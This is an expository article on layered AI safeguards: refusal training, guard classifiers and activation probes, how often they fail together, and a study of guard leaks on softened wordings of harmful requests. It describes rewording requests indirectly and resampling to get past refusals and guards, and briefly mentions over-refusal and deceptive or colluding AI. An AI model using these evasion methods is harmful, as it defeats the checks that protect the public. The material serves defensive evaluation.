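# Redundancy between refusal training and external safety classifiers

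## How a model refuses and how a guard classifier blocks

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of learned numbers, called weights, to determine which token is likely to come next. Companies that offer these models want them to help with nearly all requests but decline a few, such as requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. To do this, they use refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. They also use guard classifiers, which are separate models that label the request, the answer or both as allowed or not, and can block them regardless of what the first model does.

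Many deployed systems use both refusal training and a guard classifier, in the hope that one will stop a harmful request that the other misses. Whether this works depends on how each layer is built and what it outputs, and the two differ more than one might expect from their shared purpose.

### Refusal training

Developers begin refusal training by collecting harmful requests, pairing each with the refusal they want, and mixing these pairs into a larger set of ordinary requests and answers. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the written responses a higher probability. The refusals can be a small part of the mixture. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, cites earlier work in which a mixture with about 5% refusal pairs was often enough for safe responses to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

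The objective in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes the balance explicit:

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) \;+\; (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless } x} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the desired response a high probability. The value of $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on refusing harmful requests but may make the model less useful on harmless ones.

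A second stage usually follows, in which the model learns from judgements about its own responses. People or automated graders compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the reward, typically with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, combined supervised examples with this kind of training (*RISA*, 2026). A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, learns directly from the preference pairs without a reward model. All of these methods change the model's weights, and the resulting refusal behaviour is the trained-in layer.

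OpenAI trained its earlier models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent that a request implied. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach that replaced this with GPT-5. Each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. In a made-up example, a complete answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.2$ earns 0.18, while a general answer without the dangerous detail, with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, earns 0.5, so training favours the general answer. Refusals are now harder to count because a model may answer part of a request and withhold the rest.

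The effect of refusal training depends heavily on the training method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful prompts in one test set that drew a harmful answer fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with plain supervised examples, to 6.7% when written reasoning came before the decision, and to 1.2% with preference pairs. The same training raised refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous from 6.0% to between 34% and 60%. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the reasoning method cut harmful answers from 72.1% to 7.9% and left refusals of harmless prompts below 1%. For any study of overlap between layers, it matters that the paper used a guard classifier, Llama Guard 3, to decide which answers were harmful, because a harmful answer that the guard missed counted as a success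 for refusal training.

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. Refusal training makes the text of a refusal likely after certain requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal is usually recognisable from its first few tokens. The model produces no separate verdict of "allow" or "block", and the operator has no threshold to tighten.

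Refusal training therefore gives a model a tendency to refuse, and the same prompt can be refused on one try and answered on another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens). An automated judge labelled each response "refused", "partly answered" or "answered". Depending on the model, the label varied for 18 to 28% of prompts. Much of this variation came from requests on which the rules themselves are unclear. Labels varied for 89% of copyright requests but for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some of the variation was noise in the judge's labelling. Howard and colleagues used a much higher temperature, 2.0, and took ten samples per prompt. Of the prompts that a model refused when the software always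 picked the most likely token, 14.5 to 38.2% produced at least one coherent non-refusal in the ten samples.

Repeating a request without changing it raises the chance that a model will answer at least once. If a model declines a request 95% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one answer in eight tries is $1 - 0.95^8$, or about one in three.

### Guard classifiers and thresholds

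A guard classifier only labels text, for example as "harmful" or "harmless". It is usually also a language model, often a smaller one, and developers fine-tune it on examples paired with such labels rather than with the model responses used in refusal training. Guards differ in which part of the conversation they take as input.

An input classifier reads the request alone and can stop it before the model generates anything. An output classifier reads the answer alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, in which the output classifier computes a new score at every token and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses a threshold. This lets the user read the answer as it is generated, but the classifier has to predict from a partial answer whether the whole answer will be harmful.

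An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the request that produced it. Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has forbidden instructions for folding a paper crane. "Bring both corners to the middle, then turn it over" reveals little by itself, but after a request about cranes it is plainly one of those instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) moved Anthropic's design to exchange classifiers for this reason. This version checks the request first and then the growing answer in batches of tokens. It uses about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers because a larger model now processes the outputs.

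Labelling text and blocking it are separate steps. Stream Qwen3Guard, a guard from the makers of the Qwen models, labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design in which the software around the guard decides whether to interrupt the conversation.

Most guards compute a score $s(x)$ for a text $x$ and flag the text when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. A common way to set it is to run the guard on a large pool of harmless messages and choose the value at which it flags only a small, fixed share of them. This share is the false positive rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each guard's threshold so that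 it flagged 1% of them. A guard's recall is the share of harmful requests that score above this same threshold. Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a guard that flags everything has perfect recall.

A 1% false positive rate would wrongly block 10,000 of every million harmless requests. Production systems run at lower rates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their final system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anyone, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. When a system has two guards, false positives from both count towards the same limit, so their thresholds have to be set together. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attempts to get round the safeguards while keeping the whole system within set limits. One limit allowed at most 0.5% more false positives on multi-turn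 WildChat conversations, and another allowed up to 5% more on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

The choice of harmless pool matters as much as the percentage. In cybersecurity, harmful requests closely resemble network defenders' everyday work, so a threshold that rarely blocks general chat can still block defenders' legitimate requests.

### Activation probes

While a model processes a request, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers for every token, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. In the simplest case it is a single weighted sum,

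$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is a vector of activations, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Developers fit $w$ and $b$ and leave the model's own weights alone. Then they set a threshold, as with any other guard.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put such probes into use in Gemini against cyber misuse. The probes are attractive because the protected model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra work. The team's best probes performed nearly as well as a full language-model classifier while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Existing designs that the team trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the team developed new designs.

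A probe falls between the two layers. It is a guard because it has its own training data and threshold and can trigger a block, but its only input is the protected model's activations, which also produce the refusal or the answer. If a harmful request produces activations much like those of a harmless one, the model may answer it and the probe may fail to flag it for the same reason. A guard that reads only text doesn't depend directly on the model's activations, though it may have learned similar patterns from similar data.

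### Running, changing and paying for the layers

A model trained to refuse reads the whole conversation, as it must to answer at all, and its training has to satisfy many demands besides refusal. Whoever trains the weights creates this trained-in layer, and it stays with the weights when they are distributed, including to people who download an open-weight model. A guard runs only where somebody chooses to run it, such as the developer or a business that builds on somebody else's model. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends WildGuard, an open guard, when the operator can neither retrain nor inspect the model. A probe is less portable because its operator needs access to the model's activations, and a probe fitted to one model does not carry over to another.

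Guards are also easier to change. To alter what a model refuses, its developer has to train it again and then check that nothing else broke. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, favor keeping detection outside the model partly because building it in risks side effects on performance, complicates an already complex training process and makes later patches harder. With Constitutional Classifiers, developers edit a list of written rules, generate new examples from it and retrain only the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable guard models that take the operator's written policy as part of their input, so a new rule needs no training. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that a change now takes hours instead of weeks.

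Refusal training adds no second model to run, and its main drawback in use is that the model refuses some harmless requests. A text guard has to process every conversation again. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their pair of classifiers needs 23.7% extra computing, and OpenAI, according to Maginative, has used up to 16% of total compute for safety reasoning in some launches. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use an illustrative figure of 0.1% for a probe, and the true figure is confidential. Operators can combine a probe with a text guard. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 trial, a probe checked all traffic and passed only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

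### One request through both layers

In the paper crane example, a user asks how to fold one, and the system is not allowed to explain. If an input classifier in a live system flags the request and blocks it, nobody learns what the model would have done. Researchers studying how the layers overlap therefore test them separately. They send the request to the model without the guard and record whether the model complies. They also run the guard on the same request and record whether it flags it. Together, the two tests have four possible results.

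| | Guard flags the request | Guard misses the request |
|---|---|---|
| **Model alone refuses** | No instructions get out. The guard stopped something that the model would have declined anyway. | No instructions get out. The guard failed, and the refusal covered for it. |
| **Model alone answers** | No instructions get out. The guard made the difference. | **Leak:** the user learns to fold the crane. |

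Only the bottom right cell contains leaks, which are harmful requests that the guard misses and the model answers. The whole bottom row contains the requests that the model answers. A model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on another, so a study has to fix how many tries it allows. Karne samples the model eight times per request and counts the request as answered if the model complies at least once.

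The usual score for a guard is its recall over all harmful requests. This score counts a flagged request the same whether the model would have refused it (top row) or answered it (bottom row). Recall on answered requests, the share of the bottom row that the guard flags, measures what the guard adds.

How much a guard adds to a model's refusals depends on how often both fail on the same prompt, which is called co-failure. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100 and the guard misses 100, so each layer alone stops 90%. If the two sets of 100 don't overlap, no request gets past both layers. If they are the same 100 requests, all 100 get through, and the guard adds nothing despite its 90% recall. If the failures are independent, about ten get through. The two layers' individual success rates are the same in all three cases, so those rates aren't enough to determine how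 much the guard adds.

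## The argument for keeping both layers

Adding an external classifier can't let more harmful answers through, as long as nobody relaxes the refusal training in response. How much the classifier helps depends on how often the two layers fail together, and a short formula gives the exact relationship.

### Overlap and the leak rate

For a harmful request $x$, let $m(x)$ be the chance that the model answers it and $g(x)$ the chance that the guard misses it. A model that answers a certain prompt on one try in five has $m(x) = 0.2$ for that prompt. An input classifier usually gives the same text the same label every time, so its $g(x)$ is close to 0 or 1. The luck of the model's sampling doesn't affect what an input classifier does, so the chance of a leak on request $x$ is $m(x)\,g(x)$. (An output or exchange classifier reads the answer, so for those guards $g(x)$ has to mean the chance of a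 miss given that the model has answered.)

The leak rate is the average of this product over all harmful requests:

$$\text{leak rate} = E[m(x)\,g(x)] = E[m(x)]\,E[g(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(m(x), g(x))$$

Here $E$ is the average over requests. The covariance is positive if the guard tends to miss the requests that the model tends to answer, and negative if each layer tends to stop the requests that the other lets through.

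The same rate can be written with φ, the correlation between the two yes-or-no outcomes "the model answered" and "the guard missed". If $p$ is the model's overall failure rate and $q$ the guard's,

$$\text{leak rate} = pq + \varphi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to define when stacking safeguards is worthwhile. The product of the two failure rates, $pq$, equals the joint failure rate only when φ is zero.

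If the model answers 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and the guard misses 200, then $p = 0.1$, $q = 0.2$, and the square root is 0.12. The number of requests that get past both layers can still be anything from 0 to 100.

| How the failures fall | Leaks | Recall on answered requests | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard catches every answered request | 0 | 100% | −0.17 |
| Independent failures | 20 | 80% | 0 |
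| The guard misses 60 of the 100 answered requests | 60 | 40% | 0.33 |
| The guard misses all 100 answered requests | 100 | 0% | 0.67 |

The guard's recall over all harmful requests is 80% in every row. With 60 leaks, φ is $(0.06 - 0.02)/0.12$, or about 0.33. That is three times as many leaks as independence would give, but the guard still stops 40 harmful answers that the model alone would have given. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the gain from the second layer as

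$$p\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{guard misses} \mid \text{model answers})\bigr),$$

which stays above zero as long as the guard catches anything that the model answers. In the example, overlap halves the gain from 80 stopped answers to 40.

The guard in the last row adds nothing, yet φ is only 0.67. The correlation can't reach 1 unless both layers fail equally often, and here at least 100 of the guard's 200 misses must fall on requests that the model refuses. When $p$ is the smaller rate, the highest possible value is

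$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

This ceiling drops as the two rates move apart. Suppose better refusal training brought the model down to one answered request in 1,000 while the guard still missed 200. Then φ could be at most about 0.06, so a guard that caught none of the answered requests could still have a φ that looks like near-independence. Recall on answered requests avoids this problem because it would be zero for such a guard.

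The last row also shows that one layer can be redundant when the other is not. Switching off the guard would leave leaks at 100, but removing the refusal training would raise them to 200, because the model refuses half of what the guard misses.

In the independent row, the guard flags 800 requests, and the model would have refused 720 of them anyway. Even when φ is zero, most of a guard's flags can be for requests that the model refuses, because the model refuses most harmful requests.

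### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s when they tried to make critical systems more reliable. They had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions side by side, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that using separate teams isn't enough to make the versions fail independently.

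Their model gives each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the share of all the programs that such teams might write that would fail on it. They assume the best case for separate development, in which two randomly chosen programs fail independently on any given input. The chance that both fail on a randomly chosen input is then

$$E[\theta(x)^2] = E[\theta(x)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(x))$$

The first term on the right is what multiplication predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

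Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and somebody picks the condition at random. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability $0.5 \times 0.4^2 + 0.5 \times 0.6^2 = 0.26$, instead of the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

The gap is small for the coins because the two conditions are similar. It can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which 99% of inputs are easy for every program. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a random pair fails together on 0.37%, so the second program helps, but multiplying the individual rates predicts about 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110. The error can be serious even when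 failure rates are low. In an illustration by Eckhardt and Lee where no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail, a majority vote needed seventeen programs to reach the reliability that the independence formula predicted for five.

The same thing can happen with a model and a guard. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 harmful requests are hard and 800 are easy. The model answers 40% of the hard ones and 2.5% of the easy ones, and the guard misses 60% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones. The failures are independent within each group. The model then answers 80 + 20 = 100 requests and the guard misses 120 + 80 = 200, as before. But 48 hard requests and 2 easy ones get past both layers, for a total of 50 instead of 20. The extra leaks occur because the same requests are harder for both layers, even though the layers have no common training data and neither copies the other's mistakes.

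Indirect wording is one plausible source of difficulty. If the rules forbid instructions for folding a paper crane, both layers can easily recognise a request that names the crane, but both may miss one that describes a long-necked bird made from a square sheet. In attack experiments, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that difficulty explained much of the correlation between safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) also draws on Eckhardt and Lee's result in its study of the rules and language models that check AI agents' actions.

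A refusal-trained model and a guard classifier are less alike than two programs written to the same specification, and theory allows for that. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each development method have its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance between the two functions, as in the leak-rate formula. It can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other, and the pair then does better than independence. (Their functions average over all the programs that a method might produce, whereas $m$ and $g$ describe one particular model and one particular guard.)

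It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Littlewood and Miller computed the correlation for two sets of experimental data and found it positive in one and negative in the other. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived.

The best-known experiment in the field, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, gives evidence both for and against redundancy. They collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of those groups were still considerably less reliable than some single versions, so a developer can infer little about a particular combination from the average.

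### Reasons for two layers, and objections

One reason to keep both layers is that they can use different information. A refusal usually appears in the first few tokens, whereas a classifier that reads the output or the whole exchange can catch an answer that turns harmful later. This reason is much weaker for an input classifier, which reads the same request as the model, and for an activation probe, which reads the model's internal activations. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, point out that receiving the same inputs is enough to produce positive correlation between otherwise separate systems.

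Even giving the two layers different inputs may not make them fail independently. Aircraft designers can measure speed with instruments based on different physical principles, so that one physical cause is less likely to disable them all. But Littlewood and colleagues warn that this does not make the software behind the instruments fail independently, since the people who design that software may find the same situations hard. Similarly, a guard that reads the model's answer still has to recognise harmful content, and a specialised technical answer could be difficult for the guard as well as the model.

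The layers also have different training objectives. Training the model to be useful may lead it to answer borderline requests, and a guard's training doesn't include that pressure. But one developer often writes the policy for both layers. If the policy leaves out a kind of harm, the refusal examples and the guard's labels probably will too. Training both layers on similar data can give them other gaps in common, and a developer who uses a guard to grade answers during refusal training could pass the guard's blind spots to the model.

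Keeping the two teams apart would not fix a gap in the shared policy, and might make the gap harder to find. Similarly, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because separation would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication is an important way to catch errors in the requirements.

A guard has to be effective as well as different from the model. Littlewood and colleagues say that pairing the best development method with a very different but less reliable one can give worse results than using the best method twice. In the running example, a guard that missed 700 of the 1,000 requests but failed independently of the model would leave 70 leaks, more than the 60 left by the correlated guard that missed only 200. Littlewood and Strigini suggest making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get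 past the others. For a guard, this would mean training it on requests that the protected model answers.

Developers can update a guard faster than they can retrain the model, so overlap need not be permanent. If testers find a group of leaks, the developer may be able to block them within a week. But somebody has to find the leaks first, and the common ones tend to turn up before the rare ones. Littlewood and colleagues describe the same diminishing returns in debugging. In a database of faults in large IBM systems, a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

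Frequent updates also make test results outdated. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one input in 1,000, testers need about 4,600 representative inputs in a row without a failure, or about 46,000 for one in 10,000. A fix can introduce new faults, so the cautious approach that Littlewood and colleagues describe is to treat the changed program as new and restart the count. A developer who updates the guard weekly would have to repeat the test weekly to keep the same confidence in the leak rate.

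Two layers can help against a deliberate attacker because a single prompt has to get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that an attacker may be able to defeat each safeguard separately, but with prompts the other would catch. Far fewer prompts can then get past both layers than separate tests of each layer suggest.

But an attacker can also look for weaknesses that the layers share. In the example with hard and easy requests, the leak rate is 5% on average and 24% on hard requests, so an attacker who sends only hard requests gets through nearly five times as often. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite earlier work on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targeted a common property could defeat the combination with no more effort than defeating one member.

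The probability calculation is still useful when attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such attacks still look random to the defender, who doesn't know what attackers will try or when. The leak-rate formula still holds, but the average has to be over the requests that attackers choose, which may look nothing like an ordinary test set. Attackers also change their requests once they learn what works.

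One layer can also remain when the other is lost or weakened. Refusal training remains in place when somebody runs an open-weight model without a guard. If a customer's fine-tuning weakens the refusals of a model that a company hosts, the company's guard can still block requests. Protection is then only as good as the remaining layer, however well the two complemented each other before. In the running example, there are 100 leaks with the model alone and 200 with the guard alone.

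A second layer also protects against an unusually bad version of the first. Littlewood and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which adding a second program only halves the average failure probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The failure probability that engineers could certify with 99% confidence improves much more, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because the extra faults in less reliable programs rarely coincide with faults in the second program. Developers who release new models every few months face a similar risk, since a new release may have worse refusal training than the last. The classifier protects against this only if it catches the additional requests that the worse release answers.

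### What the second layer costs

An external classifier needs extra computing, and somebody has to build, test and maintain it. The benefit should be compared with what the same effort would achieve if spent on better refusal training. Littlewood and colleagues cite an experiment, done to commercial standards, in which a second program masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone. They add that this might be worth doubling the cost, because each further improvement to a single program gets more expensive. The same could be true of refusal training, but their example doesn't show whether it is.

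Keeping both layers can also block more harmless requests, because either layer can block one by mistake. Suppose the model refuses 30 of 1,000 harmless requests and the guard flags 10. Users lose between 30 and 40 answers, depending on how many of the guard's 10 the model had already refused. Overlap helps here, since a guard that makes the same mistakes as the model adds no new refusals. A developer who picks a guard because it behaves differently from the model on harmful requests may find that it also behaves differently on harmless ones.

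Adding up separately measured error rates can also give the wrong total. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that it refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they had calculated from the individual members. Their harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, so these are not rates to expect in everyday use, and few operators would run that particular stack. The underestimate is still worrying for anyone who sets each layer's thresholds in isolation.

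Two layers can also give false reassurance. A developer who multiplies a 10% failure rate by a 20% failure rate gets 2%, but the true leak rate could be as high as 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to practical guidance that recommends stacking defences on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. If a developer relies on the 2% figure to release a more dangerous model or loosen the refusal training, the second layer could leave the public worse off than a single layer whose weaknesses everyone knew.

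### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to alignment techniques, the methods developers use or propose to keep AI systems from causing harm. They calculate that ten techniques, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

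Dung and Mai then examine which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail. One technique trains a model on feedback from humans, and another trains it on feedback from another AI system. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts the internal activations linked to concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

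The conditions are broad. One is that developers are unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, such as accepting a less capable system. Others are extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, and collusion between AI systems. The rest are emergent misalignment (narrow training that causes bad behaviour in many unrelated areas), tasks that are about as hard to evaluate as to perform, and dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

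Dung and Mai count human feedback as vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization as vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. Debate and representation engineering look more complementary, because only dangerous generalization defeats both. That condition threatens every technique in the comparison except Scientist AI, but Scientist AI would probably involve a loss of capability that developers may not accept.

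For refusal training, the overlap between human and AI feedback matters most, because developers commonly use one or both to teach refusals. On this analysis, adding AI feedback to human feedback gives little protection under the conditions in which human feedback fails. Dung and Mai also conclude that a less reliable technique can deserve priority over a more reliable one if its failures correlate less with those of existing techniques. The example of the guard that missed 700 requests shows that this conclusion has limits.

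Dung and Mai's comparison of seven approaches leaves out monitoring, including guard classifiers. They call the omitted approaches promising additions because these differ from the seven. This is a reason to look for a second layer outside training, but Dung and Mai don't analyze whether guards share failure modes with refusal training.

Dung and Mai also acknowledge that some of their individual judgements are uncertain. In their table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, they count extreme capability gains as a failure mode in the text but mark them as unclear in the table.

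A bigger limitation is that a failure mode in this analysis is only a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The comparison doesn't include the probability of that condition or the prompts on which the technique would then fail. Two techniques could both suffer from emergent misalignment but fail on different requests, leaving few leaks, while two with no listed condition in common could fail on the same oddly worded requests. A theoretical comparison can suggest where to look for positive covariance, but it can't establish the size of the covariance, or even its sign, for a particular model and guard.

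Littlewood and colleagues came to a similar view of their own field's models, concluding that engineers have to measure dependence between failures and cannot assume the failures are independent. For refusal training and guards, that means testing both on the same requests, as Karne did.

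## Tests on identical prompts without an attacker

A September 2026 study by Karne tests a model and several guards on the same harmful requests and reports how often the guards catch the requests that the model answers. Nobody searches for weaknesses in the defences. The requests are fixed except for their explicitness, which is how directly each one states its aim.

### The same request in three wordings

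The requests come from the public test sets Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. A language model rated how explicit each request was and wrote two more versions of it, so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Two judge models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing in the same detail and that each was clearly blunter than the one before. The study kept 647 of the 714 requests. The rewriting model refused 29 of the rest, mostly about biology, so the study is weak evidence about that subject.

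Two people checked 100 of these sets by hand. They judged that the request stayed the same in 97 and 100 sets respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83. They had more trouble telling direct from blunt, and put all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33 sets, when guessing would give about 17, so comparisons between indirect and direct wording are more reliable than those between direct and blunt. The indirect versions are also longer, with a median of 46 tokens against 20 for the direct ones, so some of the effect could come from length.

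Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, with no guard, no operator instructions and no step-by-step reasoning. A judge model labelled the responses, and a request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests when they were worded indirectly, 71 when they were worded directly and 12 when they were worded bluntly. It answered 60 in their original wording, which was indirect for only 14 of the requests.

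To test whether the indirect requests were simply milder ones that Gemma was right to answer, Karne graded the answers against the original request instead of the version Gemma saw. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softer. For 297 of these, two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer. Human annotators were stricter. One judged that all 198 answers they rated gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form, and the other judged that 194 of 200 did.

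### What the guards caught

Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard take only the text of the request as input. The other three guards use Gemma's activations. The linear probe uses those at the last token of the request, and the attention probe learns which tokens to weight. Latent Guard compares the activations with averages from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Each guard's threshold flags 1% of harmless WildChat prompts and stays the same for all three wordings.

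The table gives each guard's recall on the requests that Gemma refused, and then on those that Gemma answered. The last column counts leaks among the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly.

| Guard | Indirect: refused / answered | Direct: refused / answered | Blunt: refused / answered | Leaks among the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% / 4% | 83% / 35% | 95% / 50% | 321 |
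| Qwen3Guard | 55% / 26% | 91% / 69% | 99% / 75% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% / 47% | 89% / 73% | 100% / 75% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% / 55% | 78% / 39% | 77% / 42% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% / 21% | 84% / 35% | 95% / 58% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% / 22% | 97% / 68% | 99% / 75% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% / 24% | 78% / 28% | 88% / 17% | 261 |

Every guard had higher recall on refused requests than on answered ones, in every wording. Llama Guard 3 flags 77% of all direct requests but only 35% of the ones that Gemma answers. gpt-oss-safeguard has nearly equal recall on the two groups in indirect wording, but much lower recall on answered requests in direct wording. The blunt column deserves little weight because it includes only 12 answered requests, so each one changes recall by eight percentage points.

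Depending on the guard, between 153 and 321 of the 344 requests got through. All 344 would have been answered without a guard, so gpt-oss-safeguard stopped 56% of them and Llama Guard 3 stopped 7%. The choice of guard matters a lot here, and gpt-oss-safeguard is still worth having even though it missed 153 requests.

### How much the failures overlap

Karne reports ratios between the two recall figures rather than φ, but the published rates are enough to work φ out. In direct wording, Llama Guard 3 missed about 146 of the 647 requests, or 23%. If Gemma's behaviour made no difference to the guard's misses, about 16 of the 71 answered requests would have leaked. In fact the guard missed 65% of them, which is 46. The leak rate is then 46/647, or 0.071, and the correlation is

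$$\varphi = \frac{0.071 - 0.110 \times 0.226}{\sqrt{0.110 \times 0.890 \times 0.226 \times 0.774}} \approx 0.35$$

The model fails less often than the guard, so φ could be at most 0.65 here. The observed value is a little over half that maximum.

The same calculation works for the other guards. The leaks in the next table are out of the requests that Gemma answered in each wording (71 direct, 340 indirect). Rounding in the published rates makes the φ values uncertain by up to about 0.02.

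| Guard | Direct: leaks if independent | Direct: actual leaks | Direct: φ | Indirect: leaks if independent | Indirect: actual leaks | Indirect: φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16 | 46 | 0.35 | 290 | 326 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 22 | 0.22 | 205 | 251 | 0.29 |
| WildGuard | 9 | 19 | 0.15 | 156 | 182 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 19 | 43 | 0.28 | 140 | 152 | 0.07 |
| Linear probe | 15 | 46 | 0.37 | 194 | 269 | 0.47 |
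| Attention probe | 4 | 23 | 0.38 | 186 | 265 | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard | 20 | 51 | 0.35 | 190 | 258 | 0.42 |

With direct wording, there are two to five times as many leaks as there would be if Gemma and the guard failed independently. Indirect wording produces far more leaks, but for the text guards most of them don't come from correlation within that group of requests. Gemma answers more than half of the indirect requests and Llama Guard 3 misses 85% of them, so the two would often fail together even if their failures were unrelated. For the four text guards, the actual leak counts are only 9 to 22% higher than the counts expected from independent failures. gpt-oss-safeguard is close to independent of Gemma, with a φ of 0.07.

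Differences in wording make the two systems more likely to fail together. Pooling all three wordings gives 1,941 versions, of which Gemma answered 423 and Llama Guard 3 missed about 736. If the failures were independent, we would expect 160 leaks, but there were about 378, and φ rises to roughly 0.56. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect; here, softer wording makes some versions harder. The exact value of φ depends on the mix of wordings, and few real systems receive indirect, direct and blunt requests in equal numbers.

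The monitors that read activations overlap with Gemma more than the text guards do. On indirectly worded requests, their φ is between 0.42 and 0.49, compared with at most 0.31 for the text guards. They catch more of the requests that Gemma refuses than any text guard does, but fewer of the requests it answers than three of the four text guards. A developer who chose one of these monitors for its overall recall could end up with a second layer that mostly catches requests the model already refuses.

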